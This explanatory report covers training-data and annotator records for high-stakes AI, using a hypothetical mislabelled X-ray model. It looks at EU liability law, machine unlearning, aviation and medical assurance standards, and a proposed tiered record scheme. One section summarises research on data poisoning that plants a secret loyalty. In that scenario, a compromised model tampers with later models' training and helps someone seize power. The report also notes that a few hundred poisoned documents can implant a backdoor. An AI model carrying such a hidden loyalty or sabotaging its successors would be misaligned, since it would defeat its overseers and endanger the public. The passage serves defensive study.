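The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a financial reason to keep records, although it doesn't require them to. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The X-ray model from 2024 would come under the old 1985 rules unless the developer substantially modified it after the 2026 date.

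If a similar model went on sale in 2027 and a patient died after it missed a collapsed lung, the family would have to prove that the model was defective, that the patient suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. They would not have to do the hardest part of the trace, which is showing which labels caused the defect and who made them.

The family could also ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it had. The court could do so if they presented enough facts to make their claim plausible. The order might cover test results, labelling instructions and records of individual labels. It must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile existing information into a new document, so handing over a million lines of log files might not be enough.

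In some situations, the court must presume part of what the family would otherwise have to prove:

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence it had been ordered to provide | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
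| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The last one could matter most for AI because a neural network's mistakes are so hard to trace. The second may become more important in August 2028, when Article 10 starts to apply to medical devices. A family could then argue that poor control of the training data broke a mandatory safety rule, but a court would first have to agree that Article 10 is such a rule.

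The disclosure duty could lead developers to keep either more or less detailed label records. A detailed record helps a developer show that the label was correct or that the model failed for another reason, but a claimant could use the same record to show that the developer had approved a dangerous instruction. The duty covers only evidence at the developer's disposal, so some lawyers may advise keeping fewer records. That would be risky, because a developer without records would find it harder to disprove a presumption against it. How courts will treat missing records is still unknown.

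The family would normally claim against the developer, and hardly ever against an individual annotator. A vendor could be liable if its labels counted as a defective component of the product. It is uncertain whether they would, because the directive includes intangible components but information as such is not a product. More often, the developer would pay the family and then try to recover the money from the vendor. To do that, it would need to prove whose labels caused the defect, so the batch numbers, annotator codes and attribution results would matter after all.

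Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, and the AI Act requires developers to keep documentation for the same period. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. A patient harmed by a missed early tumour might therefore sue after the developer had lawfully thrown away its documentation.

### The rules compared

The table shows what each set of rules requires or recommends. The Product Liability Directive is in the last row because it concerns disclosing existing records.

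| Rule | Source of the data | Labelling method | Individual annotator | Link to a trained model | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Yes, as a general procedure | No | General description of the datasets used | Ten years for documentation, no set period for labels |
| EU public summary for general-purpose models (binding) | Yes, mostly in broad categories | Short description | No | Yes, but only for the data as a whole | No set period |
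| California's AB 2013, generative AI (binding) | Yes, in summary | Types of labels | No | Yes, but only for the data as a whole | No set period |
| China's GB/T 45674-2025, generative AI (recommended) | No | Yes, as written rules | Yes, in logs and correction records | No | No set period |
| FDA guidance for medical devices (recommended) | Yes | Yes, including instructions | Expertise of the group, not who made each label | Yes, for datasets but not single labels | Separate quality rules: device lifetime, at least two years |
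| EU Product Liability Directive (for products sold after 9 December 2026) | Disclosure if a record exists | Disclosure if a record exists | Disclosure if a record exists and is relevant | Disclosure if a record exists | No duty to keep records; claims for 10 years, or 25 for slow injuries |

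## What stricter requirements are proposed where failures cannot be undone?

If a faulty model has already killed a patient, good records let the developer repair the model but cannot undo the death. Aviation and medical standards therefore require more checks before a product goes into use if its failure could kill someone. A few recent proposals extend this idea to training data, though hardly any mention annotators.

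### What repair can achieve

Suppose investigators in the X-ray case have traced the missed collapsed lungs to the 250 wrong labels. The quickest remedy is to withdraw the model, which stops further harm even if nobody yet understands the cause. But withdrawal does not fix the fault, and patients lose whatever benefit the model had, such as detecting large collapsed lungs at night.

Correcting the labels and retraining the model deals with the cause. Radiologists could re-read all 10,000 portable images in about 170 hours, at a minute each. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a suggestion by the commenter Audit AI that developers keep at least everything needed to retrain a model, including the dataset, the training settings and the random seed. Without the old settings, a developer can still train a new model but can't easily tell whether an improvement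 came from the corrected labels or from another change.

Retraining a large model can be very expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the effect of particular examples from a finished model. They call this machine unlearning. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats retraining without them as the gold standard. Many of the faster methods still need the rest of the training data, which the developer may no longer have or may not be allowed to use.

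One fast approach trains the model to do badly on the examples it should forget. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes such methods as very unstable, because a model can't do badly on ordinary, correctly labelled examples and stay accurate on similar ones. This objection is weaker for an X-ray wrongly labelled "normal", since pushing the model away from that label pushes it towards the right answer. But the developer would still have to decide when to stop, and too much of this training could cause false alarms.

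According to the position paper *Position* (2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning methods often failed to remove unwanted behaviour learned from poisoned data, across several types of attack and model. The methods had a list of only poisoned examples to remove, a cleaner list than most investigators would have. *Position* describes the test as informative because a model can stop reproducing a text and still keep a behaviour it learned from it.

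Training examples can leave traces in a model after it has unlearned them, even when they were not poisoned. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) compared models that had unlearned some examples with models retrained without them. The unlearned models tended to recognise slightly altered copies of the removed examples more often than the retrained models did, despite formal guarantees that the unlearning had worked.

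Even perfect unlearning would be a poor repair for the X-ray model. All 250 portable images that show a blurred collapsed lung are mislabeled. Unlearning them would remove the false evidence that a blurred edge is normal, but it would also leave the model with no portable images showing that a blurred edge is abnormal. Correcting the labels would provide 250 such images. Unlearning also removes only what investigators have found, and in the earlier example, radiologists using the attribution ranking found just 60 of the 250.

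### Why checks have to come first

All these repairs change the model, but they cannot undo harm such as a patient's death or the loss of a satellite that a faulty navigation model has steered into the atmosphere.

The longer a fault stays hidden, the more harm it does before anyone can repair it. Suppose 20 hospitals use the X-ray model, and each month at each hospital it misses one collapsed lung that staff would otherwise have treated in time. If the developer withdraws the model after six months, the fault will have affected 120 patients. Better tracing would shorten the investigation, but most of the six months may pass before anyone suspects the model.

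A simple calculation shows how reversibility affects what a developer should spend on a check before release. Let p be the probability that the training data contains a serious fault, q the probability that the check finds it, and L the harm that the fault would otherwise cause before withdrawal, expressed in money. If the developer could later undo a share s of that harm, the check prevents an expected loss of

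p · q · (1 − s) · L

Suppose p is 2%, q is 80% and L is €10 million. For a system that wrongly blocks bank payments, refunds and compensation might undo 95% of the harm (s = 0.95), so the check is worth about €8,000. For the X-ray model, s is close to zero, so the same check is worth about €160,000. Putting a price on deaths is crude, and nobody knows p in advance, but the 20-fold difference comes entirely from s.

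How severe a harm is doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Freezing a million bank accounts by mistake is severe, but the bank can undo most of the harm. Whether harm becomes permanent also depends on who can step in. If a radiologist reads every portable X-ray within the hour, a miss by the model causes little or no delay. If the hospital uses the model to decide which images can wait until morning, the same miss can be fatal. The same model may therefore need stricter checks in one hospital than in another.

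### How engineering standards grade software

For decades, aviation has graded software by the consequences of failure. Under DO-178C, the standard regulators generally accept for software on aircraft, a developer first works out the worst effect a failure could have. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how many of them require an independent check.

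| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

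The main difference between level B and level A, the top level, is that level A requires more of the work to be verified by someone who didn't do it. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives need this independent check.

Aviation regulators examine the development process closely because testing alone can't show that software is safe enough. They expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

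IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical software, has a similar scale. Software is in class A if it can't create an unacceptable risk of harm, class B if the harm could be a non-serious injury, and class C if the harm could be death or serious injury. Permanent damage to the body counts as a serious injury, so irreversibility is already part of the test. The classification also takes account of safeguards outside the software, such as a doctor who checks every result. For class C, the developer must document the detailed design of each software unit, which class B doesn't require.

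The X-ray model would probably be in class C at a hospital that uses it to decide which images can wait. But both standards were designed around conventional code, where an engineer can trace a line to the requirement behind it. The X-ray model learned the rule about blurred edges from its labels, so no line of its code contains that rule, and neither standard sets graded requirements for how a developer checks labels.

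### Data for aviation AI

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has been extending the graded approach to machine learning. Its March 2024 concept paper varies the objectives according to the software's assurance level and how much the AI does on its own. For now, EASA plans to accept machine learning only below the highest assurance levels, which excludes levels A and B for aircraft. It explains that it has little experience with the technology and that companies still have no agreed way to show they have met some of the hardest objectives.

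In the concept paper, EASA also expects the company seeking approval to create, refine and review its own annotation requirements. If the company outsources annotation, it sets the quality standard the supplier has to meet. In the X-ray case, a developer following this approach would have had to review the sharp-edge rule before anyone used it.

Other parts of the paper could help trace a failure. The company should show that it can reproduce its training process, and it should consider labelling errors, among other disturbances, when it tests whether training gives stable results. It should also give suppliers, workers and others a way to report possible risks or bias, which an annotator who thought the sharp-edge rule was dangerous could have used. But EASA's labelling objective covers whether the labels are good enough and doesn't call for a record of who made each one.

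In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal requires data traceability, quality controls and, where necessary, labelling. Companies would have to keep traceable records that support investigations. Systems in certified environments could not keep learning while in use, and updates would go through a documented process. Investigators could then trace a failure more easily, because they would know that the model had not changed since its last recorded update.

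These rules are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported from the agency's AI conference in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask companies how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets. It also argues that the effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the AI. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A white paper from the EU-backed JARVIS project (2026), which developed digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports, recommends traceability and version control for datasets.

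### Who labels military imagery?

Defence is an obvious place to look for vetted annotators, whose identity, background and qualifications are checked before they start work. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses images from satellites and aircraft. In September 2024, it invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling contract to date, worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years (NGA, 2024).

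The contract went to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020 that specialises in labelling data for classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* (2025). The company's partners include BAE Systems. The labels will help train models to recognise objects of interest in imagery, including models for Maven, a large military AI programme that the agency took over in 2022.

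Anyone who labels classified images for the US government needs a security clearance, which involves some vetting. However, Breaking Defense doesn't mention any rules about vetting annotators, and there appears to be no public US rule that requires it specifically for labelling. Clearance vetting concerns whether someone can keep secrets and resist pressure, which is relevant to sabotage, but an annotator with a clearance can still mistake a farm vehicle for a missile launcher.

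### What has been proposed so far?

The Data Foundation wants the US government to require provenance records for federal AI systems, the AI that agencies buy and the research they fund. Its other priorities are provenance methods that work for very large models and for data that passes through several organisations, oversight bodies with the power to enforce the rules, and a role for affected communities in developing standards. It says federal agencies already have more than 1,700 uses for AI. Its summary doesn't grade these uses by how much harm they could do, and it doesn't mention annotators.

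NTIA's *Calibrate accountability inputs to risk levels* favours a tiered approach, concluding that it keeps obligations in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities. Many organisations that commented wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect people's safety or rights. Some suggested stricter rules for highly capable models, possibly including certification before release. Tiers based on capability could cover a general model before anyone knows how customers will use it, but they would miss the X-ray model, which is dangerous even though it can do only one thing.

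*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most demanding proposal about training data. It addresses secret loyalties, in which someone poisons training data to give a model a hidden allegiance to a person or group. The attacker could be a foreign government, a company employee or another AI system.

Forethought thinks such an attack could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that did most of a company's research could tamper with the training of later models so that they shared its loyalty. The company's most powerful systems might then help someone seize power. The company could hardly fix the problem at that point, because it would probably be using the same compromised systems to investigate it.

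The note therefore recommends that AI companies take three measures before the danger arrives:

- They should prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another one, or changing its standing instructions.
- They should audit each trained model for hidden behaviour.
- They should track all the data that goes into training in a tamper-proof way.

Forethought argues that tracking would stop an attacker from adding data without leaving a record. The company could also filter the recorded data before training, or save it to guide the audit afterwards. In January 2026, Forethought believed that audits from the outside could probably still catch a secret loyalty, but that this might change as models got better at hiding one. It expected that the first two measures would not be enough in the long run without the third, and suspected that leading companies were then doing only the audits.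 It wants research to start early partly because companies would need time to build the infrastructure for complete records.

The note reports no experiments, and Forethought calls it rough and says it is less confident than usual in its conclusions. Even complete tracking wouldn't reveal which data is harmful. The research on subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass through data that looks innocent. Forethought suggests being particularly careful with data generated during training and accepting it only if the company has tracked and vetted its source. Vetting annotators wouldn't be enough either, because an employee could add data after labelling was finished.

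### A possible set of tiers

No published standard appears to link records about individual annotators to whether a failure can be undone. The table below therefore combines measures from this and earlier sections into a scheme that no regulator or standards body has adopted.

| Tier | When it applies | Records | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset records | The developer can easily correct the main harm, as with a bad film recommendation | Sources, labelling method, instructions and version of each dataset, and which model used it | Tests of the finished model |
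| 2. Label records | The harm is serious, but people can mostly undo it or compensate for it, as with a wrongly refused loan | Tier 1, plus a record for every label with a pseudonymous identifier, the instruction version and any corrections | The developer reviews all instructions and checks a sample of labels and records |
| 3. Full trace | A failure could kill someone, injure them permanently or destroy something irreplaceable before anyone can step in | Tier 2, in signed, tamper-evident logs, with annotators' names held by an independent custodian | Vetted annotators, independent double labelling and a rehearsed trace |

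Without the phrase "before anyone can step in", the top tier would cover almost every system, because nearly any system could contribute to a death through a long enough chain of events. A developer that wants to use tier 2 for a medical system should have to show that the safeguard works in practice, since a doctor who approves hundreds of results a day may catch very few mistakes. The developer could, for example, measure how often doctors overrule the model when it is wrong.

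Records in every tier need a minimum storage period. In *AI System Documentation*, NTIA agrees that developers should keep documentation throughout a system's development and use, and for some years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper suggested three years after use ends, while a group of music organisations wanted at least seven. If the hospital used the X-ray model until 2034, the developer would have to keep the records until 2037 under the first proposal, or until at least 2041 under the second. For tier 3, the longer period seems more sensible because some injuries take years to appear.

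### What would have happened to the X-ray model?

The X-ray model belongs in tier 3 if the hospital relies on it to decide which patients need urgent attention. Double labelling would probably have been the most useful measure, but only if at least one of the two readers had not followed version 2.3 of the instructions.

Suppose instead that a second vendor wrote its own instructions and its readers found 80% of the blurred cases. They would have disagreed with the first label on 200 of them. There would also have been many ordinary disagreements. If each reader made independent mistakes on 5% of the other images, they would disagree on

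2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

of them, or about 930 of the remaining 9,750 portable images. A radiologist would therefore have had to settle about 1,130 disagreements, which takes around 19 hours at a minute each.

About 24 of the disputed images would show a collapsed lung with a sharp edge, and 200 would show one with a blurred edge. The difference would have been hard to miss, and it would have given anyone who compared the two groups a good reason to read the first vendor's instructions before the model reached a hospital.

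Vetting would have made little difference, because A-0217 was a trained radiographer who followed the instructions. Vetting would have been more useful against a rented account. Signed logs wouldn't have prevented the mistake either, though they would have stopped the subcontractor from later replacing version 2.3 with a safer rule and blaming the annotators.

For a rehearsed trace, the developer could secretly change 250 labels, train a test copy of the model on the altered data, and ask a separate team to explain the resulting failures. The team would use the real records and contact the real vendors. The developer would measure how many of the altered labels the team found and how long it took. Because the developer knows which labels it changed, it could also see which attribution method works best on this model. It must keep the altered labels and the test copy separate from the real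 product.

The team might also discover problems during a rehearsal, such as a vendor that takes six weeks to answer or a custodian's list that stops in March. The developer could then fix them before release, while the annotators are still at work and remember what they did.

### Objections

Cost is the most common complaint about strict rules for AI. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* cites unnamed experts who warn that EASA's framework may require significant investment, especially from companies with few resources. For the X-ray data, if a second reading takes 30 seconds and costs €40 an hour, and radiologists charge €150 an hour to settle disagreements, double labelling all 200,000 images would cost about €114,000.

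This is slightly less than the €160,000 that the check was worth in the earlier calculation, and different assumptions could easily reverse the result. Double labelling only the portable images would cost about €6,000 and would have caught this fault. A developer could therefore concentrate double labelling on the patients whom a mistake is most likely to kill and take a smaller sample from the rest, accepting a higher risk of missing a fault in a group that nobody expected to be a problem.

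Delay can also lead to deaths. EASA notes that some uses of AI reduce existing risks, and a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might be safer with an imperfect model than with none. This is a good reason to allow limited use under close supervision while the checks continue, but a weaker reason to skip them, because the benefit depends on the model finding collapsed lungs in the sickest patients, where this one failed.

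Another objection is that the largest models could never meet the requirements for tier 3. Longpre and colleagues describe their training data as massive, widely sourced and under-documented. Reading 10 trillion tokens once would take one person about 57,000 years at 250 words a minute without a break, so it isn't feasible for people to label such a collection twice.

Developers can still log data that no human reads, since software can hash every file. That would provide the kind of record Forethought wants, but it wouldn't ensure that the content is harmless. Fine-tuning and preference datasets are much smaller, so a developer could apply the stricter rules to the examples that affect a critical task. But a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining can be enough to plant a backdoor, so careful fine-tuning doesn't make up for unknown text in the pretraining data. A model trained on such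 text shouldn't make irreversible decisions on its own.

The same problem arises when a company builds a critical product on another developer's general model. That developer may never have expected a hospital to use the model. Requiring every general model to meet tier 3 would be unrealistic, so the tier should depend on the use. The company that sells the hospital product would have to obtain the missing records, choose a model with better documentation, or prevent the model's mistakes from causing permanent harm.

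EASA's concept paper similarly allows a company that can't fully meet the objectives on learning or explainability to monitor the AI's output and switch to a conventional backup system if something looks wrong. This monitoring can't replace the safety assessment. For an X-ray, the backup would be a radiologist who reads the image soon enough to affect the patient's care. If no such backup is possible, the company may have to do without the general model, just as EASA is keeping machine learning out of the most critical aircraft systems for now.

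A more basic complaint is that a developer can have complete records and still have a dangerous model. In the X-ray case, every entry in A-0217's record could have been accurate, and the model would still have missed the same patients. Keeping the records might also leave staff less time to look at the images.

A direct test would have cost less than any of the records. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than 10% of blurred collapsed lungs, the developer would need the model to find all of 29 blurred cases, each confirmed by a CT scan. A model that missed 10% would pass that test just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). A model that missed nearly all blurred cases would almost certainly fail on at least one of the first three. A developer that could afford only one extra measure should probably choose a test like this.

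But someone has to think of the test first. The developer in the X-ray case had no reason to suspect blurred edges. Independent double labelling would have revealed the pattern without anyone looking for it. The best protection against empty paperwork is to make release depend on results. If the rehearsal team can't find the altered labels, or the vendor can't produce the annotators, the developer has to fix the problem before selling the product, even if the forms look complete.

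### The strike on the school in Minab

Even perfect training data records would not explain some irreversible failures. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the death toll at 123 children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) calls it the worst case of civilian harm from US operations in decades.

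According to Outlook India, a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Hindustan Times also mentions faulty intelligence and old imagery. Attention has focused on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the US company Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

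If the reports are right, the central problem was that people and software used outdated intelligence about the building at the time of the strike. A model trained on perfectly labelled images could still have given a bad recommendation based on that intelligence, and investigators could trace every training label to a vetted annotator and find nothing wrong. Training records would matter only if a model had also misread the images, and neither outlet's headline findings include that.

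Investigators would instead need records about the live data, including the date of the latest image of the building, who last confirmed what the building was used for and when, whether the software displayed those dates, and what the people who approved the strike saw. A tier 3 targeting system would also need to check before each strike that the target had been confirmed recently, and block the strike if it hadn't, because records alone would only help explain the deaths afterwards.
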